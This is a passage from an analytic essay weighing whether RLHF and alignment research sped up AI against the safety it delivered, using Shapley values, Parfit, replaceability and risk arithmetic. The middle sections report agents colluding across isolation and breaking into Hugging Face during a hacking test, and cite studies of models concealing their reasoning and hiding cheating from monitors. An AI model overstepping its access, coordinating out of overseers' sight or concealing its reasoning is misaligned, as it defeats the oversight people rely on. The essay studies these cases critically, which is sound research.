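There can be an honest reason for counting the acceleration and the safety benefit differently. A company looking for a better product would eventually have wanted a way to make models follow instructions, but it might never have published a study like the one Christiano's team published in 2020, which showed how the method breaks down when a model is trained too hard. In that case, someone else would have caused the same acceleration without producing all of the safety benefit. A researcher who makes this argument has to say which parts of the work only a safety team would have done.

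Christiano has made an argument of this kind against himself. He says that most of the research meant to build on RLHF did not work well with GPT-3 and started working only with later models. He had expected methods such as debate to give interesting results on one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but he underestimated the model size needed by a factor of about 100. He says he could therefore have let other people develop RLHF and meanwhile worked on approaches that suited smaller models. He thinks this is the most convincing argument that his work had little impact. If it is right, he is not to blame for the acceleration, but he also loses much of the credit for his work.

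### Three factories and a lake

Suppose three factories stand beside a lake, and waste from any one of them is enough to kill all the fish, which we'll count as a harm of 90. All three dump their waste. If any one of them had not, the other two would still have killed the fish, so each factory's counterfactual impact is 0, even though together they did harm of 90. Each owner can truthfully say that he made no difference. Philosophers call a result overdetermined when several causes were each enough to produce it.

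The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who published it in 1953, is a way of dividing such a total. Imagine the factories starting to dump one at a time, and note how much harm each adds when it joins. Then take the average over every possible order:

φᵢ = (1/n!) × the sum, over all n! orders, of [v(those before i, and i) − v(those before i)].

Here φᵢ is the share of factory i, n is the number of factories, and v is the harm a given group would do on its own. Three factories can join in six orders. Whichever joins first adds 90, and the others add nothing. Each factory joins first in two of the six orders, so its share is (2 × 90) / 6 = 30.

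Now suppose the lake can absorb the waste from two factories but not three. If any one of them had kept its waste out of the lake, the fish would have lived, so each has a counterfactual impact of 90, and the three impacts add up to 270. This is like the three people lifting a piano. In the Shapley calculation, the last factory to join now adds 90 and the others add nothing. Each factory comes last in two of the six orders, so its share is again 30.

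| | Counterfactual impact of each | Sum | Shapley value of each | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one factory is enough | 0 | 0 | 30 | 90 |
| All three are needed | 90 | 270 | 30 | 90 |

Shapley values always add up to the harm actually done, so three people who cause a harm together cannot all calculate that they contributed nothing. That makes them a good way to divide the bill for cleaning up the lake, but a much worse guide to blame. If the manager of one factory had good reason to think that her waste was clean water, her share is still 30, but she is not at fault. Blame also doesn't have to add up to a fixed total. If two men plan a murder together, a court can hold each of them fully guilty.

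The shares also depend on who is included. If a fourth factory could also kill the fish on its own, each share would fall to 22.5, even though no factory had behaved any better. Calculating shares for RLHF would require deciding whether to count the investors, the chip designers and the contractors who ranked answers. It would also require knowing what every possible subgroup would have done without the rest. Habryka and Christiano needed much less information for their estimates, and they still disagreed.

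The method can also mislead someone who is still deciding. If only George is willing to take the job, 60 people die, and if only his rival is, 90 die. If both are willing, George gets the job and 60 die. George therefore adds 60 deaths when he comes first in the order, and −30 when he comes second and displaces the rival. The Shapley value averages these and assigns him 15 deaths for accepting, although accepting saves 30 people if the rival would otherwise take the job.

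The philosopher Derek Parfit gave a similar warning in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A hundred miners are trapped underground, and four people standing on a platform can raise them to safety. You could be one of the four, or you could go elsewhere and save ten other people on your own. If you go, a fifth person will take your place on the platform. If you stay, your equal share of the hundred would be 25 lives (or 20 by the Shapley value, if all five volunteers count), which is more than the ten you could save elsewhere. But 110 people live if you go, rather than 100, so you should go.

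It can be right to rely on a replacement, as when a rescuer leaves the platform because someone else will step in. She is reasoning just as Hinton did.

### Acts that do harm together

Parfit did not think this reasoning excused everyone whose act made no difference. He imagined two gunmen who shoot a man at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. If only the effects of each separate act matter, neither gunman did anything wrong, because the man would have died anyway. Parfit included this way of judging acts in his list of five mistakes. He thought an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

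Parfit needed to say who belongs to the group, since the man would also have lived if the two gunmen and a passer-by had all acted differently. His answer was that the people who together do the harm are the smallest group whose members would have prevented it if they had all acted differently. This excludes the passer-by but includes the owners of all three factories when any one factory could have killed the fish, so no owner can be excused because the others would have killed the fish anyway.

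George's situation is different because Parfit's principle is about acts people actually perform, and George's rival has not done anything yet. A similar case is a gunman who shoots while another waits on a roof in case he misses. Few people would excuse the first gunman because of the second. Their reaction counts against the claim that harmful acts are wrong only if refusing would have prevented some of the harm. But if the first gunman fired only to wound, knowing that the second would otherwise shoot to kill, people would judge him much less harshly, and that is closer to what the older chemist was asking of George.

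RLHF researchers became easier to replace over time. In 2017, hardly anyone else was trying to train large neural networks on human comparisons, so a replacement was at most a possibility. By the autumn of 2022, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had all trained dialogue models with RLHF, and if any one of them had stopped, the other two would have continued. When Anthropic held Claude back, OpenAI still released ChatGPT. Anthropic's restraint may have delayed the race by a few months, but it could not prevent the race by itself.

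If the race was harmful, Parfit's principle applies to the companies that were by then building such products, and none of them can clear itself by saying that the others would have gone ahead anyway. The people in those companies were at fault only if they knew, or could have found out, that the companies' actions would together cause harm. The principle also requires a group large enough that the harm would not have happened if all its members had acted differently. If a company with no interest in safety would have launched a similar product a year later, the alignment researchers, acting together, could have prevented a year of acceleration but not the race.

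### Who the replacements were

Ngo's main point about replaceability in *What just happened?* concerns the launch of ChatGPT. He expects that the team told themselves someone else would do it if they did not. But he argues that the people most likely to do it were other researchers who also said they were motivated by alignment and were making the same excuse. He calls this, at the very least, "a colossal coordination failure".

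Christiano's best example of a replacement is Schulman, whose team he believes built ChatGPT. He thinks Schulman moved to language models because GPT-3 had succeeded where other approaches had not, and would have done so without the earlier work on RLHF. Schulman has similar taste in research, and Christiano thinks he would "pretty obviously" have built this or something equally good. Christiano also doubts that nobody else would have developed RLHF. He thinks that if people had not adopted it, this would probably have been because cruder methods worked just as well.

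Habryka did not find the example convincing because Schulman was himself partly motivated by safety. His best guess was that Schulman would not have worked on RLHF if someone had argued forcefully to him that it was removing an obstacle to selling AI. Christiano doubted this, because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things. Neither says that anyone made this argument to Schulman at the time, so both are guessing about his character. What is known about Schulman fits both descriptions. He co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early paper that helped make alignment a practical field, and gave an alignment reason for WebGPT, but Ngo says that he worked primarily on reinforcement learning.

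Even if Christiano is right, the example helps him less than it seems to. Schulman worked at the same company and could draw on the papers and code that Christiano's team had produced. If Christiano is excused because Schulman would have done the work anyway, the same reasoning excuses Schulman, and both are in the position of the factory owners. To find out what difference alignment researchers made as a group, one has to ask who would have been left to do the work if none of them, including Leike, Irving and Amodei, had done it.

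Habryka said that the best evidence would be RLHF teams at organisations that owed nothing to Christiano or his colleagues, and he could not find any. Anthropic had one, but its founders had come from OpenAI. He put the time between GPT-3 and ChatGPT at a year and a half, but it was almost two and a half years. This strengthens his point, because rivals had longer to set up a team and still did not. He did not mention DeepMind's Sparrow, but Irving had led that project after moving from OpenAI, and Leike and Legg had co-authored the 2017 paper.

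Some evidence, though, suggests that someone else would have done the work anyway. Academic researchers in France and Germany had been publishing on reinforcement learning from comparisons since about 2011, with no particular interest in the dangers of powerful AI, so the basic idea was available to anyone. Once companies saw that they could sell language models, they would have had strong reasons to look for it. Ngo himself does not believe that everything depended on a few people. He disagrees with Hao's claim in *Empire of AI* that OpenAI's huge models were "the opposite of inevitable" and could only have come from OpenAI. Computing power was getting cheaper, and he thinks someone would have used it.

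Without the alignment researchers, other people would probably have developed something like RLHF, but later. A delay of a year or two is a guess, but it fits the evidence better than no delay or no RLHF at all. This would have delayed powerful AI by much less. Christiano was easier to replace than the group, so he can fairly use the excuse that someone else would have done it anyway for part of his work, but alignment researchers as a whole can use it for much less.

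### Choosing for many people at once

Ngo proposes that people tempted by the excuse should assume they are choosing on behalf of a significantly wider range of people than just themselves. He compares someone who reasons about marginal differences to an investor who believes the stock market is in a bubble but plans to buy now and sell before it bursts. The investor's success depends on what everyone else does, many of them are planning the same thing, and their buying makes the bubble bigger. Ngo does not trust himself, or almost anyone else in the field, to think clearly about such cases.

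A small change to the factory example shows how the rule is supposed to help. Suppose three researchers can each publish a method. Each publication does good worth 5, but if any of them publishes, the method does harm of 90. Each researcher expects the other two to publish, and concludes that joining them adds 5 and no further harm. All three publish, and the result is 15 − 90 = −75. If each had chosen as though deciding for all three, none would have published, and the result would have been 0.

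The rule works here because the three researchers are the only people who could do the harm. Suppose a company that doesn't care about the harm might also develop the method, with probability p, whatever the researchers do. By holding back, the three researchers give up 15 and prevent an expected harm of 90 × (1 − p), which is worth doing if p is below five in six. If the company is 90 percent likely to go ahead, they prevent an expected harm of only 9, so they should publish. People who choose for many no longer count each other as outsiders, but they still have to estimate what outsiders will do.

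It is harder to see why one researcher should follow the rule when the others are not following it. She would give up something useful, and the harm would happen anyway. In *What just happened?*, Ngo offers six reasons, of very different kinds:

- She is setting norms for the field, which helps to build trust.
- Others will copy her, because they trust her judgement or because she has made it more acceptable to act as she does.
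- It is worse to underestimate one's influence than to overestimate it, since people who underestimate it are deciding something more important than they realise.
- Someone who is right about the danger of AI is more likely to be right about other things, so her work may matter more than most people's.
- Other people's decisions are logically correlated with hers.
- Many people have the moral intuition, associated with Kant, that one should act only in ways that everyone could.

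The appeals to norms and copying assume that one person's refusal leads others to refuse, and the example of the three researchers shows how strong that effect would have to be. If one of them refuses, and each of the others then independently has a chance q of refusing too, the harm is prevented only if both do. Counting the good that everyone gives up by not publishing, her refusal is worthwhile if q is more than about 30 percent. A well-known researcher might have that much influence over two close colleagues. Ngo thinks that the success of Christiano's predictions led other people to trust OpenAI's strategy, so a public refusal by him would probably have influenced others, while a new employee's would not.

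People also have to know about a refusal before they can copy it. A member of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague says in a comment that in early 2023 the group discussed several ways to get more out of language models, including giving them room to write out their thoughts. The group thought these ideas would obviously advance capabilities, so it wrote nothing about them and went on with its theoretical work. He says it got almost no credit for this and had trouble keeping people and raising money. It also couldn't set a norm, because hardly anyone knew that it had held anything back. Ngo replied that communities which do give credit for such decisions will be more effective in the long run. But it is hard to check whether someone really had a dangerous idea and kept it quiet.

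Researchers' decisions can be correlated even if none of them knows what the others chose. If two researchers have read the same arguments, talk to the same friends and want the same things, whatever persuades one will probably persuade the other. When one of them decides that joining a company is justified, she learns something about how many people like her are deciding the same thing. Philosophers disagree about whether that gives her a reason to choose differently, since her choice does not cause theirs. But she can at least conclude that her estimate is wrong if it assumes that nobody else is making the same one. The correlation is also strongest among people who think alike, and on Ngo's account those people were the most likely replacements.

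His point about underestimating one's influence is weaker. People who overestimate their influence can turn down good work needlessly, or take on too much because they think everything depends on them. The suggestion that people who are right about AI are probably right about other things is even riskier, because Amodei could have used it to argue that he was the person who should build GPT-3.

The rule also leaves open how to describe the choice. "Should people like me join AI companies?" may get a different answer from "Should people like me join AI companies to test their models for dangerous behaviour?" Some choices are also fine for some people to make even though it would be bad if everyone made them. If everyone became a dentist there would be no food, but the world needs some dentists. To apply the rule sensibly, people would have to ask how many alignment researchers should work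 at AI companies, and whether there are already too many. Ngo says that the rule is blunt, especially for people in unusual positions, and that applying it takes judgement, though he would rather people applied it too much than too little. He thinks that those who follow it will be much less likely to join unethical organisations to reduce the harm those organisations do, or to race because they believe they are "the good guys".

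Marks, whose team at Anthropic works on scalable oversight, asked whom the rule is for. Ngo had compared the AI race to the build-up to the First World War, in which each country had plausible reasons to arm. Marks accepted this as a criticism of people who want their favourite company to win. But he was less sure that it applied to medics, who treat the wounded and wish the war would stop, or to engineers who make weapons more accurate to spare civilians, knowing that this will also make their army more effective. Ngo liked the comparison with the engineers and thought it fitted Marks's own work.

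If every medic on both sides follows the same policy, more of the wounded live, and both armies gain about equally from the soldiers who return. If every engineer on both sides follows the same policy, each attack may kill fewer civilians, but commanders may attack more often. The engineer is a more hopeful version of George, because he does the work well and expects it to save people.

Marks uses a test similar to Ngo's rule. He asks himself whether he would be glad for every AI developer to know about his research. If so, he thinks, he is probably not doing it mainly to help Anthropic win. He admits he has been publishing less lately and that this may be a bad sign. Some of the unpublished work is dull, some would reveal how Anthropic trains its models, and some makes models more valuable. To publish that last kind, he would have to argue with colleagues who want to stay ahead of competitors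 or who worry about speeding them up. Ngo replied that engineers who work on targeting weapons would have the same trouble getting permission to publish.

Ngo ends the essay by promising another on the mindset that "someone else will do it", which he believes distorts many decisions in the field. Alignment researchers are better placed than George to deal with this mindset. George knew about his rival only what the older chemist told him, but the people who might have replaced Christiano were mostly his current and former colleagues. Christiano could have asked them what they would do if he stopped, and whether they would stop too.

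## Weighing the acceleration against what the safety work achieved

RLHF may have brought powerful AI forward by a few days to about two months. But it may also have made AI safer, and a large enough gain in safety would outweigh the acceleration. Comparing the two requires a common measure, and people who worry about AI usually choose the chance of a catastrophe in which AI kills most people or takes control from them.

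### What a lost month costs

Let s be the amount by which a piece of research lowers that chance by making AI systems safer. Let t be the time it costs, in years, by speeding AI up, and let v be the amount by which one more year of preparation would lower the chance. The net reduction in risk is then

s − t × v.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an extra year would cut the chance of catastrophe from 20 percent to 18, because researchers would learn more and governments would have longer to make rules. Losing four weeks, a thirteenth of a year, would then raise the chance by about 0.15 percentage points. Research that sped AI up by four weeks therefore did good on balance only if its findings cut the chance by more than that. The percentage is small, but 0.15 percent of everyone alive is about 12 million people.

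Nobody has measured any of these quantities. The table gives the safety gain needed to break even, in percentage points, for several guesses.

| Time lost | Extra year worth 0.5 points | Extra year worth 2 points | Extra year worth 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 0.004 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 4 weeks | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| 2 months | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.83 |

The largest figure is about 200 times the smallest. Two people could agree that RLHF cut the risk by a fifth of a percentage point and still disagree about whether it did more good than harm. Someone who thinks RLHF sped up AI by four weeks, and that an extra year would cut the risk by two points, will find a small net benefit. Someone who puts those figures at two months and five points will find a net harm of more than half a point.

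An extra year could even increase the total risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that delay exposes people for longer to other dangers, such as synthetic biology, which a superhuman AI might help them avoid. If each year without such an AI carries a 0.3-point risk of some other catastrophe, the extra year in the illustration is worth 1.7 points rather than two. If alignment researchers would learn nothing useful in that year, it is worth −0.3, and speeding AI up makes people safer. Delay therefore tends to help if the risk from AI is large compared with all other risks combined. Most people who took up alignment research because they feared a catastrophe believe the risk is that large, so they cannot easily treat lost time as harmless.

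### Safer at the same level of ability

The safety gain is easy to overestimate because AI systems often behave better simply as they become more capable. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes and understands better what people want. Comparing two equally capable models, one built with the safety research and one without it, can isolate the effect of the research. If the first is safer, the research achieved differential progress, which means advancing safety faster than capabilities. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), the physicist Michael Nielsen traces the term to a 2002 paper by Bostrom, who wanted humanity to hold back dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones.

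In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues looked for this separation in benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to measure safety. They checked across dozens of models whether those with more general knowledge and reasoning ability also scored better on safety. On many benchmarks, safety scores rose closely with general ability, and both rose with the computing power used in training. One of the researchers, commenting on *What just happened?*, said this was true of about half the benchmarks they tested, including those for how well a model matches human preferences, which is what RLHF trains for. A company could therefore build a bigger model, see its safety scores rise and announce progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". They recommend that anyone who proposes a safety benchmark report how closely its scores follow general ability.

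The study does not show that RLHF did nothing for safety, because a correlation across models cannot show how a particular model would have behaved without the training. OpenAI's comparison of InstructGPT with plain GPT-3 is better evidence, because the two share an architecture. InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3. This is a narrow kind of differential progress, though neither model could have caused a catastrophe. The correlations also come from models that are more than two years old, and a reader of Ngo's essay has asked for figures from 2025 and 2026.

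### How much worse today's systems could be

Marks thinks the case against RLHF leaves out its benefits. In his comments on *What just happened?*, he objects that Ngo assumes the benefit is close to zero without examining it, and he describes three ways AI could be in a worse state than it is now.

- Models as capable as today's could do a great deal of damage, and mostly don't because they refrain from it, with some help from outside safeguards.
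- Models could reason in a form that nobody can read. Today's write out something like their thoughts in ordinary language, which people can monitor.
- Models could be good only at tasks with an easy measure of success, such as making money or attracting users. Today's can also gather information, investigate how other AI systems behave and help with alignment research.

Marks attributes much of this to companies building AI out of language models, which he considers safer than what they might have built otherwise. If DeepMind's early plans had succeeded, for instance, the leading systems might be agents that learned to compete in simulated worlds and had no particular connection to human language.

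Events in 2026 have tested the first two points. In July, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration..." (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

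The models' restraint failed in most of these agents at the same time, in a setting that rewarded hacking. Marks had allowed for something like this, saying that AI systems sometimes cause "a medium amount of havoc" under certain conditions. The attack also had a narrow purpose, and models with the same skills and no restraint could presumably have done much worse. Still, it is hard to infer from good behaviour in ordinary use how models will behave when a test or a task pushes them to behave badly.

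The attack gives some support to Marks's second point, because investigators could learn something about the agents' aims from their reasoning and messages. But a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer. In "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic slipped hints into exam questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about a quarter of the cases where it had used one. Companies can also accidentally destroy their ability to learn from a model's reasoning. "Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior" (2025), by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, found that a model penalised for writing about its plans to cheat learned to leave the plans out and kept cheating. Companies have since replaced the models used in both experiments, but the pressure on models to leave things out of their reasoning grows as developers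 train them more heavily on results.

Even where Marks is right that things could be worse, alignment researchers may not deserve the credit. Ngo agrees that much has gone better than expected, but he thinks the field mostly got lucky. Marks accepts the need to separate luck from achievement. Language models write in words because they were trained on text, whatever their developers thought about safety. Researchers can claim credit for the safety of language models only if they helped steer companies towards building them, as Irving did at DeepMind, and in that case the acceleration also counts against those researchers. Ngo adds that people who preferred language models because they feared reinforcement learning should have hesitated before applying it to those models.

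Marks also values small improvements because he hopes that each generation of AI will help people make the next one safe. This requires every generation to be good enough at safety research to be useful, and not to sabotage it or take over. If that plan has any chance, a model that is slightly more honest or slightly better at investigating its successors makes everything afterwards a little safer, so the gain could grow over time, just as an early speed-up can. Ngo objects that nobody can tell how close such a system is to failing, so developers can believe the plan is working until it fails.

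### Control and power

*ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) argues that the fundamental problem is the power that superhuman AI would give to whoever uses it, so making AI obedient would not remove most of the danger. Nielsen asks whether there might be a "recipe for ruin", meaning a cheap and easily made technology that could kill most of humanity. One candidate is a virus as contagious as measles and as deadly as Ebola that spreads before people feel ill. Another is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms with molecules that are mirror images of the normal ones, which immune systems might not recognise. If such recipes exist, an AI that is brilliant at science will make them easier to find, even if it obeys its users.

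Companies can train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but Nielsen thinks this protection is unstable. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that for a few hundred dollars he could retrain a freely available model to be far more helpful with making pandemic agents. Armies and intelligence agencies can also use alignment methods to make models obey different orders. Nielsen calls alignment work "market-supplied safety" because companies pay for it to make their products acceptable. They have much less reason to pay for better government or for screening orders of synthetic DNA. Two years earlier, *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (Nielsen, 2023) made the complaint about acceleration by comparing practical alignment work to the mechanism that controls when a nuclear bomb explodes, since nobody would build bombs that went off at random.

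Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that AI escapes control and causes a catastrophe, and another 10 percent chance that people cause one with an AI that obeys them. Suppose also that alignment research lowers the first risk by 0.2 percentage points but speeds AI up by four weeks. If an extra year would lower only the first risk, by two points, losing four weeks adds about 0.15 points of risk, and the research does slightly more good than harm. If the extra year would lower each risk by two points, losing four weeks adds about 0.31 points, and the research does more harm than good. This is why Nielsen's argument matters even to someone who still fears losing control of AI.

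Nielsen believes that many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction, or something about as bad, more likely, though he says he has never hoped so desperately to be wrong. One reason he might be wrong is that a problem can be worth reducing even if it isn't the fundamental one. Another is that lost time matters only if people would have used it, and governments that ignored AI before ChatGPT might have ignored it for another month. Nielsen raises a more general doubt. Someone in 5000 BC who heard that people would one day be a thousand times more destructive would have expected disaster, but laws and institutions improved too. He replies that it would be foolish to count on them improving fast enough this time.

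Nielsen does not know what everyone should do instead. He suggests that researchers ask whether their work makes AI companies more powerful or helps the rest of society govern AI and defend itself. Much of the work on RLHF makes the companies more powerful, though once researchers have published a method, people outside the companies can study it too.

### Problems that companies can see

The cryptographer Wei Dai makes a similar complaint that doesn't depend on Nielsen's view of the danger. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), he separates problems that company leaders and policymakers can easily understand from those they can't understand or don't notice. It is easy to see that an AI insults customers, but much harder to see that an AI giving sensible advice today would get difficult moral questions badly wrong if it had more power. Leaders are unlikely to release an AI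 while they can see a serious unsolved problem, so solving the visible problems brings the release forward and leaves less time for the hidden ones. Dai considers making a hidden problem visible almost as good as solving it.

Raymond Arnold, who works on LessWrong, put a version of this to Marks. He argued that companies will work on visible problems anyway, because they lose money by ignoring them, and that solving those problems early doesn't give anyone more time. Suppose the first alarming incident would come in 2027, and leaders would then spend two years dealing with it. If safety research has sped up the industry by a year, the incident comes in 2026 and leaders still spend two years on it. People lose a year before the incident when they could have been thinking about harder problems that nobody pays to solve. Arnold therefore starts by assuming that commercially useful safety work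 is "probably worse than useless", unless someone can give a specific reason to think otherwise.

This changes the safety gain as well as the time lost. If OpenAI would never have released a chatbot that constantly embarrassed it, then without RLHF the public would have had no ChatGPT for a while, rather than a nastier one. A researcher therefore cannot claim credit for protecting users from the nastier version, because nobody would have launched it.

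One commenter replied that Arnold had confused two levels of visibility. A problem may be obvious enough for a company to spend money on it without being obvious enough for the world to wait until someone solves it. If companies would release the next model anyway, solving a visible problem early could prevent harm. The commenter still accepted a weaker version of the argument, that researchers make less difference on visible problems because companies will give them more attention regardless.

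The evidence favours the reply. A reader of Dai's post pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI in 2025, about a week after the company's chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, as Axios reported in "OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face" (August 2026). But in early September it began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. So an alarming incident can slow a company down, but this one did not make OpenAI wait for a general solution.

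In a footnote, Dai summarises a different defence from Christiano, who argues that hidden problems sometimes can't be solved until the visible ones have been. Christiano therefore meant RLHF as a first step towards scalable oversight. As a practical example, Marks says that if researchers tested debate between AI systems without having tried RLHF, they couldn't tell whether the debate had helped or whether any improvement came entirely from the human ratings.

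This defence is good for the early experiments, which researchers needed as a point of comparison. It is weaker for turning the method into a product, since they could have made the comparison without millions of users. Its value also depends on whether the next step follows, and Ngo says it mostly hasn't. Another reader of Dai's post thinks RLHF has made hidden problems worse. That is possible, because RLHF rewards any answer that people like, even if it has a fault they don't notice.

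### Whether a faster start means a slower finish

Some people have argued that speeding AI up early was itself a safety measure. Their argument depends on the idea of an overhang, which is unused capacity for fast progress, such as idle computing power or untried methods, that someone could later exploit suddenly. Suppose nobody invests much in language models until 2030. Chips are plentiful by then, and companies go from harmless models to dangerous ones in a single year. If companies start earlier, with fewer chips, dangerous models might arrive in 2028, but only after three years of models that are strong enough to learn from and too weak to take over. On these invented dates, dangerous AI arrives three years sooner, but people have three years to learn from weaker models instead of one.

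Christiano used this argument to defend RLHF. In a passage quoted in *What just happened?*, he says that without RLHF people would have underestimated AI for longer, "slowing progress now but leading to faster and more abrupt change later". He would much rather the first systems able to transform the world cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion. If they cost $1 billion, a company that realised their value could quickly spend several times as much.

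Ngo answers that on the simplest view, doing things earlier lets people do more later. Progress slows afterwards only if something else becomes scarce. But people in the field found reasons to speed up one input after another, including algorithms, investment and public understanding. Some worked on visas for AI researchers, and others considered starting a large European project. If they speed up everything, nothing is left to slow progress. Even chips, which had seemed the hardest input to increase, now attract vast sums. Ngo remembers Altman arguing that faster progress on algorithms would reduce the overhang in computing power, and remembers hearing later that Altman planned to raise enormous amounts of money for chip factories.

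Several prominent safety researchers also take seriously the possibility that AI will soon improve its own software so quickly that the supply of chips hardly matters. Ngo does not expect this, but he thinks anyone who does has to admit that work meant to use up spare hardware has brought the danger closer.

One commenter defended the original argument, saying that even such an explosion would go more slowly on fewer chips, so it is safer for it to happen early. Another replied that it now seems likely to come just when companies are adding chips fastest, about the worst possible time. Even Marks says that the overhang arguments "seem bad or half-baked in retrospect" and credits Ngo's point about software. He is right to drop them, because they depended on the supply of chips growing at much the same rate whatever happened to AI. In fact, successful AI products gave investors a reason to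 pay for more chips.

### No safety field, or a better one

People who say that alignment research made things better or worse are comparing it with different alternatives. In the comments on *What just happened?*, a reader named Tom argued that if everyone concerned about safety had refused to do capabilities research, today's systems would be better aligned for their level of ability. In that case, most of Anthropic's staff might have been working on alignment, instead of about 90 percent working on capabilities.

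Another reader, Lukas, objected that making something worse normally means leaving it worse than if one had done nothing. By Tom's standard, he said, one could accuse effective altruists, who try to do the most good with their time and money, of harming farm animals because some of them work on other causes. Tom granted that AI at a given level of ability was probably no less aligned than it would have been without the safety field. He still thought the field might have done better by following other strategies that were obvious and within reach.

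Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 18 percent now, but would be 20 percent if the safety field had never existed and 16 percent if the field had stayed out of capabilities research. The field has then lowered the risk by two percentage points and could have lowered it by two more. It did no harm overall, but its members may still have chosen badly and may regret not taking the better course.

The right way to decide whether the alignment field did harm is to compare the world with the field to a world without it. Without the field, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would have lacked some of their founders, early money and staff. The acceleration to count against the field is therefore much larger than RLHF's share, and the comparison favors the field less than it first appears to. Tom's concession was about safety at a given level of ability, and does not cover the time lost to acceleration.

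A better baseline for deciding whether researchers should regret their choices is the best realistic alternative they could reasonably have seen and taken. One commenter imagines that everyone worried about AI had stayed away from anything that might speed it up. In that scenario, Google, Facebook, Nvidia and the universities would have carried on more slowly, with fewer people in charge who took the danger seriously, and politicians would have heard warnings only from outsiders. That may be too gloomy, since outsiders have sometimes persuaded governments to act, but Tom's alternative would have had drawbacks of its own. Researchers also had options between refusing everything and helping to launch products. Christiano, for example, could have published his experiments and argued publicly against scaling up.

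### Whether anyone can know the answer

The philosopher James Lenman doubts that people ever know whether their actions do more good than harm. In "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000), he imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman. A hundred generations later, one of her descendants is Adolf Hitler. The bandit could not have known this. Lenman thinks nearly everyone is in the same position, because even small acts affect who meets whom and which children are born, and the effects people can foresee are a tiny part of the total.

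Hilary Greaves answers part of this worry in "Cluelessness" (2016). If a man helps an old woman across the road, he holds up a few drivers, and in time this changes which people exist. But he has no more reason to think the change will produce a tyrant than to think it will prevent one. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness, and she thinks he can reasonably ignore it and help the woman. Complex cluelessness is harder. A donor who pays for mosquito nets saves children's lives, and also affects how many people there will be, how they earn a living and how much fuel they burn. The donor has reasons to expect some of these effects to be good and others to be bad, and no reliable way to tell whether the good outweighs the bad.

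RLHF involves both kinds. Christiano's team certainly changed who met whom, but can ignore that effect. There are specific reasons, however, to expect both lost time and safer models, and one counts against the work while the other counts for it. The break-even figures range from 0.004 to 0.83 points, and sensible estimates of how much RLHF reduced the chance of catastrophe might range from almost nothing to a full point. Nobody has good grounds for choosing one number from each range, so nobody can say with confidence whether RLHF did good or harm overall.

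That conclusion does not favour the researchers, because someone who says the harm cannot be known cannot also claim to have made the world safer. Lukas agreed with Ngo that it is hard to reason about what would have happened otherwise, but said he saw no good alternative to trying.

Comparing parts of the work with each other is much easier. Researchers learned about the limits of RLHF from the 2020 summarisation study. They also learned some things from helping to launch ChatGPT, but the launch sped AI up far more, and companies had every reason to do it without their help. Anyone who thinks that losing time is harmful should rate the study above the launch, whatever the exact figures.

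### Risks imposed on other people

Even a reliable total would leave out who gains and who loses. Suppose RLHF made AI no safer, but brought forward a powerful AI that could cure every disease. About 60 million people die each year, so if the AI prevented all of those deaths, having it four weeks sooner would save almost five million people. If an extra year of preparation is worth two points, losing four weeks of preparation would cause about 12 million deaths on average. If the extra year is worth only half a point, the loss would cause about three million deaths, and going faster would save lives on balance.

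But the people who gain are mostly those who would have died in those four weeks, while everyone shares the risk, including young, healthy people who never agreed to it. Most people would not let a drug company expose a whole city to a dangerous gas, even if the drug it was making would save slightly more people elsewhere than the gas would kill.

In "Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm" (1999), the philosopher Seana Shiffrin imagines a rich man who cannot land on an island, so he drops cubes of gold on it from his plane, each worth $5 million. One breaks a man's arm. The injured man gains from the gold and may be glad of it, but Shiffrin thinks the donor has still wronged him by risking injury merely to make people richer. By contrast, she thinks a rescuer may break an unconscious man's arm if that is the only way to save him from something worse.

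If RLHF lowered the total danger to each person, its inventors are like the rescuer, and they don't have to weigh one group's gains against another's losses. If it raised the danger but gave people better software and faster growth in return, they are more like the man in the plane. In that case, useful products are not enough to justify the work, even if most users are pleased with them. The researchers have to argue that they made a catastrophe less likely for the same people they put at risk.

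## How incentives and emotions distort judgement of one's own record

When nobody knows whether a piece of work did more good than harm, the people who did it can usually find a respectable argument for whatever they would like to believe. A researcher might have shares in an AI company, friends at work and ten years of papers on human feedback. She then has many reasons to conclude that human feedback was a good idea, but most of them are not evidence. If she finds arguments for a choice she made for other reasons, she is rationalising, and she may not notice.

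People can also judge themselves too harshly. Hindsight makes the danger look more obvious than it was, and anxious people may blame themselves for a race that hundreds of people started. Guilt can even be flattering. Robert Oppenheimer ran the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled John von Neumann saying of him that some people profess guilt to claim credit for the sin.

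### Staying with a failed choice

In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) had 240 business students play a financial manager. Half chose which of a company's two divisions should get $10 million for research, then saw figures for how both had done over the next five years. The other half saw the same kind of figures but read that an earlier manager had made the choice. All the students then divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

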